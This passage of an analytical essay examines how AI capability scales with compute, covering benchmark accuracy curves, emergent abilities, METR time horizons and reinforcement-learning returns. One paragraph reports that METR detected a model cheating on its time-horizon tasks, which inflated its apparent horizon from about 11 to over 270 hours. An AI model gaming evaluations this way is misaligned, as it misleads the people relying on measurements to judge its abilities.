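The link between loss and test accuracy also depends on the models' training data and on the text used to measure the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that models with the same loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design, as long as they were trained on the same data. The link is much weaker between models from developers that use different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' ranking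 on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The correlation rose to 0.81 when they instead measured how well each model followed worked solutions to the problems, giving more weight to the informative words.

*Capability Salience Vector* (2025) describes a similar improvement from weighting tokens by their relevance to a test. The weighting reduced the typical error in predicting MMLU scores from about 15 points to 4, although the unweighted average did slightly better on HellaSwag. A developer scaling up a fixed recipe can therefore learn a good deal from loss, but an outsider comparing two companies' models by loss learns little about which is more useful.

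### What it takes to go from 35% to 70%

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) plots the accuracy of many companies' models directly against estimated training compute, without using loss. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rises 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is the slope used in the first section. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the slope is about 17 points, with much more scatter. Some of the smallest models scored below chance on GPQA Diamond because they could not handle the question format.

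A rise from 35% to 70% on GPQA Diamond is a gain of 35 points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that takes 35/12, or about 2.9, tenfold increases. This is roughly 800 times the compute, close to the claimed figure. The same doubling on MATH Level 5 takes about 115 times the compute.

The table adds two tests from Krajewski and colleagues, HumanEval (short programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Their table of fitted coefficients appears to have mislabelled columns. If the columns are relabelled to match the measured scores, α is about 0.18 for HumanEval and 0.37 for GSM8K.

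| Accuracy doubles from | GPQA Diamond, straight line | MATH Level 5, straight line | HumanEval, S-curve | GSM8K, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | below guessing | 4 times the compute | 8 times | 2.6 times |
| 20% to 40% | starts below guessing | 15 times | 25 times | 4.5 times |
| 35% to 70% | 800 times | 115 times | 470 times | 18 times |
| 45% to 90% | 5,600 times | 440 times | 100,000 times | 230 times |

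In the table, doubling accuracy takes anywhere from less than three times the compute to a hundred thousand times. Much of this variation comes from the starting score, since doubling a low score takes fewer points. The S-curve adds to the variation because gains slow near the top. On HumanEval, the fitted curve is steepest at a score of 37%, where it gains about 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, but at 90% it gains only about 4. The straight lines used in the table don't include this slowdown, so the last row probably understates the compute needed on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5.

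How steeply scores rise depends heavily on the test, even for the same models. Scores on GSM8K rise about twice as steeply as scores on HumanEval, perhaps partly because a tenth of the Apple team's training data was mathematical reasoning. When the team trained models on general web text alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed near chance at every level of compute it tried. All the team's models were small by current standards, so the figures for scores of 90% are extrapolations.

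Epoch AI's slopes do not isolate the effect of compute, because the models compared also differ in data, design and release date. Newer models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 score higher than older ones that used the same amount of compute, which Denain attributes to better algorithms. The comparison also leaves out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody outside the companies has good estimates of their training compute.

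Scores have risen much faster than the slope suggests. In Epoch AI's records, Claude 2, released in July 2023, scored 35% on GPQA Diamond, and Grok 4, released two years later, scored 87%. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 52-point gain would take more than 20,000 times the compute. If training compute doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in two years, which would add about 14 points. Even a hundredfold increase would add only 24. Most of the gain must have come from elsewhere, including better algorithms and longer reasoning. The 800-fold figure is a fair estimate of the increase needed to double a score through training compute alone, but it is a poor basis for predicting how long a doubling takes.

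### Two older results on exponential costs

The phrase "exponentially more data" comes from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, in which Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that match images to captions or generate images from text. They listed 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of fish or household activities, and counted how often each appeared in the models' training data. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly fixed amount each time the number of examples grew by a fixed factor, which is a logarithmic return. The pattern held when they removed 50 million of the 200 million training images, choosing those most similar to the tests.

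This is good evidence about image models, but often a poor match for the claim about language models. The researchers compared common concepts with rare ones and did not vary compute. If the pattern also held for a whole dataset, ten times as much data of the same kind would give every concept ten times as many examples and raise its score by the same fixed amount. But most concepts are rare, so a developer could do better by looking for examples of those than by collecting more of everything.

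CSET's December 2023 projection of programming scores is closer to the claim. It started from OpenAI's scaling curve for GPT-4, which covered 23 HumanEval problems of one difficulty level. CSET assumed that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train, so the curve gave a pass rate of 64% for a $10 million model and 74% for GPT-4. That tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points. The next four tenfold increases add about 4 points each, reaching about 91% for a trillion-dollar model, as one would expect on the upper part of an S-curve.

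A system built on GPT-4 held the record in November 2023, at 94.4%, which was already above this projection. CSET calculated that reaching this score by scaling alone would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. The record was for the whole test and the projection for a selection of its problems, so the comparison is not exact, but no plausible correction would close so large a gap. The projection correctly described diminishing returns to one input but was almost useless for predicting what models would soon be able to do.

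### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All of these curves rely on abilities being predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described some that apparently were not. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. If this is common, a tenfold increase in compute might not improve performance on a task at all, or might suddenly make the task possible.

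In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a more gradual measure would show steady improvement (recounted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Suppose a model is given a multiplication problem with a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and errors are independent, its share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The model has been improving all along, but a score that counts only complete answers starts near zero and then rises sharply.

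The argument clearly explains some of the reported cases, but it is less clear that it explains all of them. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored two multiple-choice tests with gradual measures, including the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, so gradual scoring does not always remove the bend. But a model that cannot yet tell the options apart will tend to spread its probability evenly among them, so a flat start is not very surprising on the probability measure either.

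A stronger reply comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), in which Zhao and colleagues trained the same small model on addition many times, each with a different random starting point, and then tested it on longer numbers than it had trained on. The results fell into two clusters even when the researchers replaced exact-answer scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the model's worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation in this case. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such jumps can look gradual across a large population of models. If more compute raises the chance of landing in the better cluster, the average improves steadily even though each model either has the ability or lacks it.

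Schaeffer's own later work with Schoelkopf also weakens the hope that better scoring would make abilities predictable. On their multiple-choice tests, they used a gradual measure called the Brier score, which penalises confident wrong answers. It was hardly easier to predict from compute than the probabilities it is calculated from, because it still depends on the wrong options. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that by late 2026 researchers had seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

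The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before calling an ability emergent: using a continuous score, grouping questions by difficulty, varying the prompts and removing any worked examples. Removing the examples matters because some apparent new abilities may come from a model getting better at picking up a task from examples in its prompt.

A sudden jump in accuracy can matter to users even when the scoring method explains it. Someone who needs the product of two numbers has no use for an answer with only eight of its ten digits correct. CSET raised the possibility that small improvements could "unlock" complex tasks in this way, and suggested breaking such tasks into steps whose success rates researchers can predict. Performance on the whole task can then jump even though the steps improve gradually.

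### When a test runs out

A test is informative only on the sloping part of its S-curve. On the flat part below the slope, as Patel and colleagues note, small models and half-trained ones can all get the same score on a hard test, so developers cannot tell which is best. On the flat part above it, even a large improvement adds only a few points. GPQA Diamond has 75 points between guessing and a perfect score, which would cover about six tenfold increases in compute at Epoch AI's slope. But scores rose through most of that range in the two years between Claude 2 and Grok 4. Even if another tenfold increase produced a much more capable model, it could score at most 13 points higher than Grok 4.

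One remedy is to combine many tests of different difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical model from Epoch AI that estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty and a slope for each test. Because many AI models have been run on several tests, the statistical model can place results from easy and hard tests on a common scale. The resulting index now covers 264 models and 59 tests, from chess puzzles to research-level mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

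A common scale of this kind has no ceiling at 100%, so it can still measure progress after models score close to 100% on individual tests. It depends on new tests that are still hard for the best models. Like Altman's logarithm of resources, it has an arbitrary zero, so "twice as capable" has no meaning on it.

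## How small gains in accuracy become longer tasks

The length of task a model can finish has no ceiling at 100%, and it comes in familiar units such as steps or hours. It also depends on accuracy in a way that makes late gains worth more than early ones. Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors are independent, the model completes the whole task with probability p^k. Setting p^k equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can do at that rate:

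k = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When errors are rare, −ln(p) is almost the same as the error rate, so the task length at 50% success is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the feasible task ten times longer. At lower accuracy, much larger gains can add very little length. A model that improves from 30% to 60% per step still fails most two-step tasks.

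### Whether this makes the returns exponential

The online post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* used this arithmetic to defend spending exponentially more on compute. It argued that steady gains in one-step accuracy improve success on long tasks exponentially. A commenter, nostalgebraist, objected that p^k is a polynomial in p, not an exponential. The length of the longest feasible task does grow faster than linearly as p rises, but that is a weaker claim than the post's, and it describes the gains from accuracy rather than from compute.

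To get the return to compute, suppose the error per step falls as a power law, A/C^a, where C is compute. The length at 50% success is then about

k = (0.69/A) × C^a,

which is a power law with the same exponent. Measuring length instead of accuracy removes the ceiling but does not improve the exponent. By Fogelson and colleagues' estimate, halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, so doubling the length of task does too. These returns are far below linear. They would be linear only if twice the compute halved the error.

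Accuracy cannot keep rising by a fixed number of points for each tenfold increase in compute all the way to 100%. If it could, the result would look much better, because a model whose accuracy per step went from 90% to 95% to 100% would go from 7 steps to 14 to infinitely many. But the length of task a model can do depends on how its accuracy changes just below 100%, where such a trend cannot continue.

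Under the power law, exponential growth in compute still produces exponential growth in task length over time. If compute doubles every six months and halving the error takes 90 times the compute, task length doubles about every 39 months, compared with the seven months that researchers first measured. For compute alone to double task length every seven months, halving the error would have to take only about 2.2 times the compute.

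The same growth can look like a slowdown on a test of single steps. For the task length at 50% success to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98%. The gains in accuracy shrink from 21 points to 2 while the length keeps doubling. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They accept that the returns in accuracy diminish, but argue that the model's value need not diminish with them, and suggest that short tests understate the economic value of further scaling.

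### A long task made of easy steps

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether models behave as the formula assumes. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out the instructions wrongly.

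In the main experiment, all but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first step. A model that stayed at 99% accuracy would have an even chance of getting through 69 turns without a mistake, but the accuracy of the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. However, Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes in each family, too few to fit a scaling law.

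The models did worse than the formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. One possible reason was that the text they had to keep track of was getting longer. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of previous turns, inserting a chosen share of wrong answers, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. The more errors the record contained, the worse they did. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest it arises because training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

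Making models larger did not eliminate self-conditioning, but versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps models could complete in a single turn. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, these lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%, differences that an ordinary test could hardly detect.

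The experiment is good evidence that small differences in reliability matter over long tasks. It is weaker evidence about real work, where a model can often notice and undo a mistake, because the scoring gave no credit for such corrections. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### From steps to hours

Real tasks do not divide neatly into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR timed skilled professionals on the tasks and averaged the successful times for each one. Each AI model then attempted each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped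 curve to the model's success rates against the logarithm of human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves, which is that a model has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the p^k formula with minutes as steps. Each model would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. A model with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

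The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kwa and colleagues had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which is reasonably close given the noise. The half-life model fit human performance less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of 6% at 12 hours, but the measured rate was above 20%.

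Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a curve that allows the failure rate to change during a task. The fitted rate fell as the task went on for every model, and it fell faster for people. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate was probably not constant.

The data may not support that conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of half the tasks and a 10% chance for the other half. Its average success rate is 50% at one hour, 41% at two and 33% at four. If the chance were 50% per hour for every task, the rates would be 50%, 25% and 6%. The average for the mixed tasks falls more slowly, as if the model became more reliable during a task, although its failure rate on each task never changes.

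*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this point in general and uses repeated runs to get around it. If failure rates are constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. Zhao found no model whose results clearly showed a falling failure rate. For the five leading models in METR's original data, the results pointed to a rising one. This depends on several assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in METR's newer data the result disappears for tasks whose times were measured on people.

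A rising rate would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, but reasoning models did not self-condition in their experiment. Zhao's other explanation is that a task's difficulty for AI may grow faster than the time people need to do it. Either way, failure depends on more than bad luck at a random step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Running such a model again will often produce the same failure.

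### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and suspected that growth had sped up in 2024. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the doubling time at 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Some of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

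The online post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It also cites an estimate that compute historically grew three to four times a year, as did horizons. Algorithms, training methods and the tools available to models were improving at the same time, so these figures don't establish the returns to compute alone. Plotting horizons against compute would suggest linear returns before 2024 and better than linear returns since, but would not separate the effect of compute from those other improvements.

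Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% ranges for the 50% horizon:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 | 70 minutes |
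| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 | 3.1 hours |

The range for Claude Opus 4.6 covers about three and a half doublings, or 15 months of progress at the rate since 2023. The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR calls any measurement above that length unreliable. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on five and estimated the rest. The shortage was worse in the original suite. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, where the best models of 2025 were advancing.

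Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), tested how much the results depend on the analysis. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times might have inflated the best models' horizons by about 30%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction. Excluding the tasks METR had made public cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. These uncertainties are large for any one model but small compared with the growth since GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes.

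Cheating made the measurements even harder. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. R&D World reported that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement.

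*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, came with a revised chart that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

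### Half the time, on tidy tasks

A success rate of 50% is too low for most unsupervised work. METR uses it because it is the easiest rate to estimate, and says the choice barely affects the trend. In the original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. If both keep growing at that rate and the 80% horizon is a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, it will reach any given length two doublings later, or about 14 months.

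More recent models fit this reply less well. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon grew by less than half. Some of this difference may come from the method, because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve and push the two estimates apart. Barry found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon would have nearly doubled.

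Much less is known about higher success rates. Under a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon would be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the existing data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's implies a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take many more short tasks and very reliable scoring.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people METR times have no background in the project. METR acknowledges this, and compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. But work that passes an automatic test may still be unacceptable. In research listed among METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would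 have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests.

Ramez Naam makes this objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, where he argues that internal figures from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work than METR's chart suggests. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

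OpenAI's estimates, published in November 2026, support the point that agents handle shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. In October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. A public model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks had come out eight months earlier. The evidence on growth is more mixed. The success rate on the same group of research tasks had been 23% in March, so the odds of success nearly tripled in seven months. If the odds are inversely proportional to task length, as they roughly are on METR's curves for o3 and GPT-5, the 50% horizon also nearly tripled, which means it doubled in less than five months. This is a rough calculation from one group of tasks, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, but it suggests that performance on real work can improve quickly even when it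 is far behind performance on the benchmark.

### Whether "exponential" depends on the yardstick

Doublings of the time horizon are not necessarily equal steps in ability, even if the horizon is measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks is for AI, then compared that difficulty with the time the task takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

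Gregory Lewis raised a more radical objection in an August 2026 post, arguing that general capability has no natural unit. Tests can rank models, but any rescaling that keeps the ranking fits the results equally well. The table shows one imaginary series of models on three scales, again assuming that the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length.

| 50% horizon | Doublings since the first model | Success on a four-hour task |
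|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 2 hours | 1 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 32 hours | 5 | 89% |

As with the board-game programs, the shape of the curve depends on the scale. If a new model appears every few months, the figures in the first column grow exponentially, those in the second rise in a straight line and those in the third level off. Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in the real data. They calculated an ability score for each model from its odds of success, without converting it into time. Once rescaled, these scores almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons. The same results therefore show steady progress when measured as ability and exponential progress when measured in hours.

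The exponential growth in hours is still real. An hour of human work is a real unit, and it matters to anyone deciding how large a job to hand over. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" here means that METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. When the horizon doubles, a model can take on jobs twice as long, but it does not necessarily produce twice as much value.

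Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn against assuming that longer tasks will follow the same relation between time and difficulty. If difficulty rises as little between a day's work and a week's as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, horizons could grow rapidly with little improvement in the models. If difficulty rises steeply, horizons could stall while the models keep getting better.

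## What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning return

Sinha and colleagues found that models could carry out far more steps when they reasoned before answering. That ability comes from two uses of compute that the scaling laws for loss do not cover. After pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers can train it further with reinforcement learning, and whoever runs the finished model can use more inference compute on each answer.

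Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the ones that passed more likely. In the main experiments of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), each round used 48 mathematics problems and 16 attempts at each. An attempt can be thousands of tokens long but is marked right or wrong only once, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. Jared Kaplan has remarked that reinforcement learning barely changes the loss, so researchers usually measure its returns by accuracy.

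A model can use inference compute to write one long chain of reasoning before its answer or to make many separate attempts at the same problem.

### The o1 chart

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. It includes two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the best American high-school mathematicians. One plots accuracy against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute spent on answering. In both, the points lie close to a straight line.

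The compute axes are logarithmic, so the straight lines show logarithmic returns. OpenAI left the numbers off those axes, so readers could not tell how much compute any score required. The charts also cover only the steep middle part of an S-curve.

The straight line does not even show that o1 reasons well. In an essay for Forethought, Ord compared the charts with an experiment called *Large Language Monkeys*, in which researchers ran ordinary models on each problem up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. Those results also rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%. Ord guessed that o1 was doing better than this brute-force method, but he found little evidence of this in the charts.

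A steeper line or a higher ceiling would be better evidence. For example, alpha-beta pruning gives game-playing programs a steeper line by skipping moves that cannot affect the result. At best, this doubles the depth they can search with the same compute. The compute needed still rises exponentially with depth, but with half the exponent.

Comparing two models on such a chart is also hard if they never use the same amount of compute. A few months after o1, OpenAI reported that its successor, o3, had scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which o1 had reached 32%. That version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much inference compute as o1 did on its low setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this test. Some of the gain surely came from a better model, but the chart could not show how much.

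### Twice the score for 100 times the training

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord (2025) read values off the o1 charts. Each chart covers a hundredfold range of compute, and the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep as the line for inference. A later OpenAI chart, which uses another version of AIME, extends the training curve through o3. The last column of the table converts Ord's readings into odds.

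| What grew | Increase | AIME score | Odds of a right answer grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute, o1 | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 16 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 4 times |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 and o3 | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 21 times |

The middle row comes about as close as any published result to the claim that doubling accuracy takes exponentially more compute. At that slope, raising accuracy from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take 10,000 times the compute. When accuracy is expressed as odds, the returns to both inference and training compute look like power laws, and doubling the odds takes roughly three times the inference compute or ten times the training compute.

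Ord found that training and tokens trade off at the same rate across models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published how much GPT-5 received, so this result is weak confirmation.

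Poor returns did not matter much at first because reinforcement learning used so little compute. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for it as for pretraining. If o1's reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as its pretraining, a tenfold increase would have raised total training compute by only 9%. Once the two stages use equal amounts, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached this equal split. In the November 2025 revision of his essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord expected one or two more jumps from scaling up 10 or 100 times, and then an end to gains that need little extra compute.

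Ord also estimated that matching one generation of GPT models, about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This estimate is much less certain, because it combines the slopes above with two older estimates, one of them from board games, that 100 times the training is equivalent to about 1,000 times the inference. Epoch AI's comparison of models by training compute suggests a smaller gap. Models with 100 times the compute scored 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond and about 34 points higher on MATH Level 5, which is close to the 33 points that 100 times the reinforcement learning added on AIME. The tests differ, so this is only a rough check, but it does not support Ord's estimate.

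Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt the slopes. They come from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost. Better methods can also steepen the curve. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, a widely used method, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3.

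### Whether the training curves level off

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) on this question and found that their curves did level off. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For ScaleRL, the researchers' own recipe, B was about 2 in one set of runs. At that value, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute, which is a much better return than a logarithm gives. At ten times M, just 1% of the gain remains, so more compute adds almost nothing.

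The curve, fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, also closely matched the second half. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* points out that such fits are still far from the pretraining laws. The fits forecast the end of a training run from its beginning, which helps a developer compare recipes on the same starting model.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems that the model practises repeatedly. Khatri and colleagues raised it in several ways. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer lifted it from 52% to 61% under an early version of the recipe. Allowing longer answers slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning. So a flat curve may only mean that the developer has to change something other than the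 amount of training.

Companies reported straighter lines in 2026. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes logarithmic improvement over thousands of training steps, in a model that reached 97% on the 2025 AIME. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) has similar curves, including one for problems that the model had not seen in training. But Meta measures compute in steps, and a step uses more compute when the model writes longer answers, so the returns to compute could be better or worse than they appear in the chart.

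A good fit to an unfinished training run is poor evidence that its gains will continue, because a straight line and an S-curve are hard to tell apart until the S-curve bends. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs of a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

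Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found no single logarithmic law that held throughout training in the game Craftax, and argues that no such law exists for reinforcement learning in general.

The return on reinforcement learning also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on records of human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly fixed amount to the score, and that amount grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. For the smallest model they compared, the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

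If this holds at large scale, each kind of training increases the gain from the other. The combined gain would be roughly the product of two logarithms, so if both inputs grow exponentially over time, the score on an unbounded scale would rise faster than linearly. However, Shen and colleagues mostly observed the early part of their curves, before any ceiling.

### Trying again

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning could also have come from repeated attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that training often raised the share of problems their models solved in one attempt but lowered the share they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.2. It had become better at choosing a strategy that usually works, but it sometimes dropped one that works only rarely.

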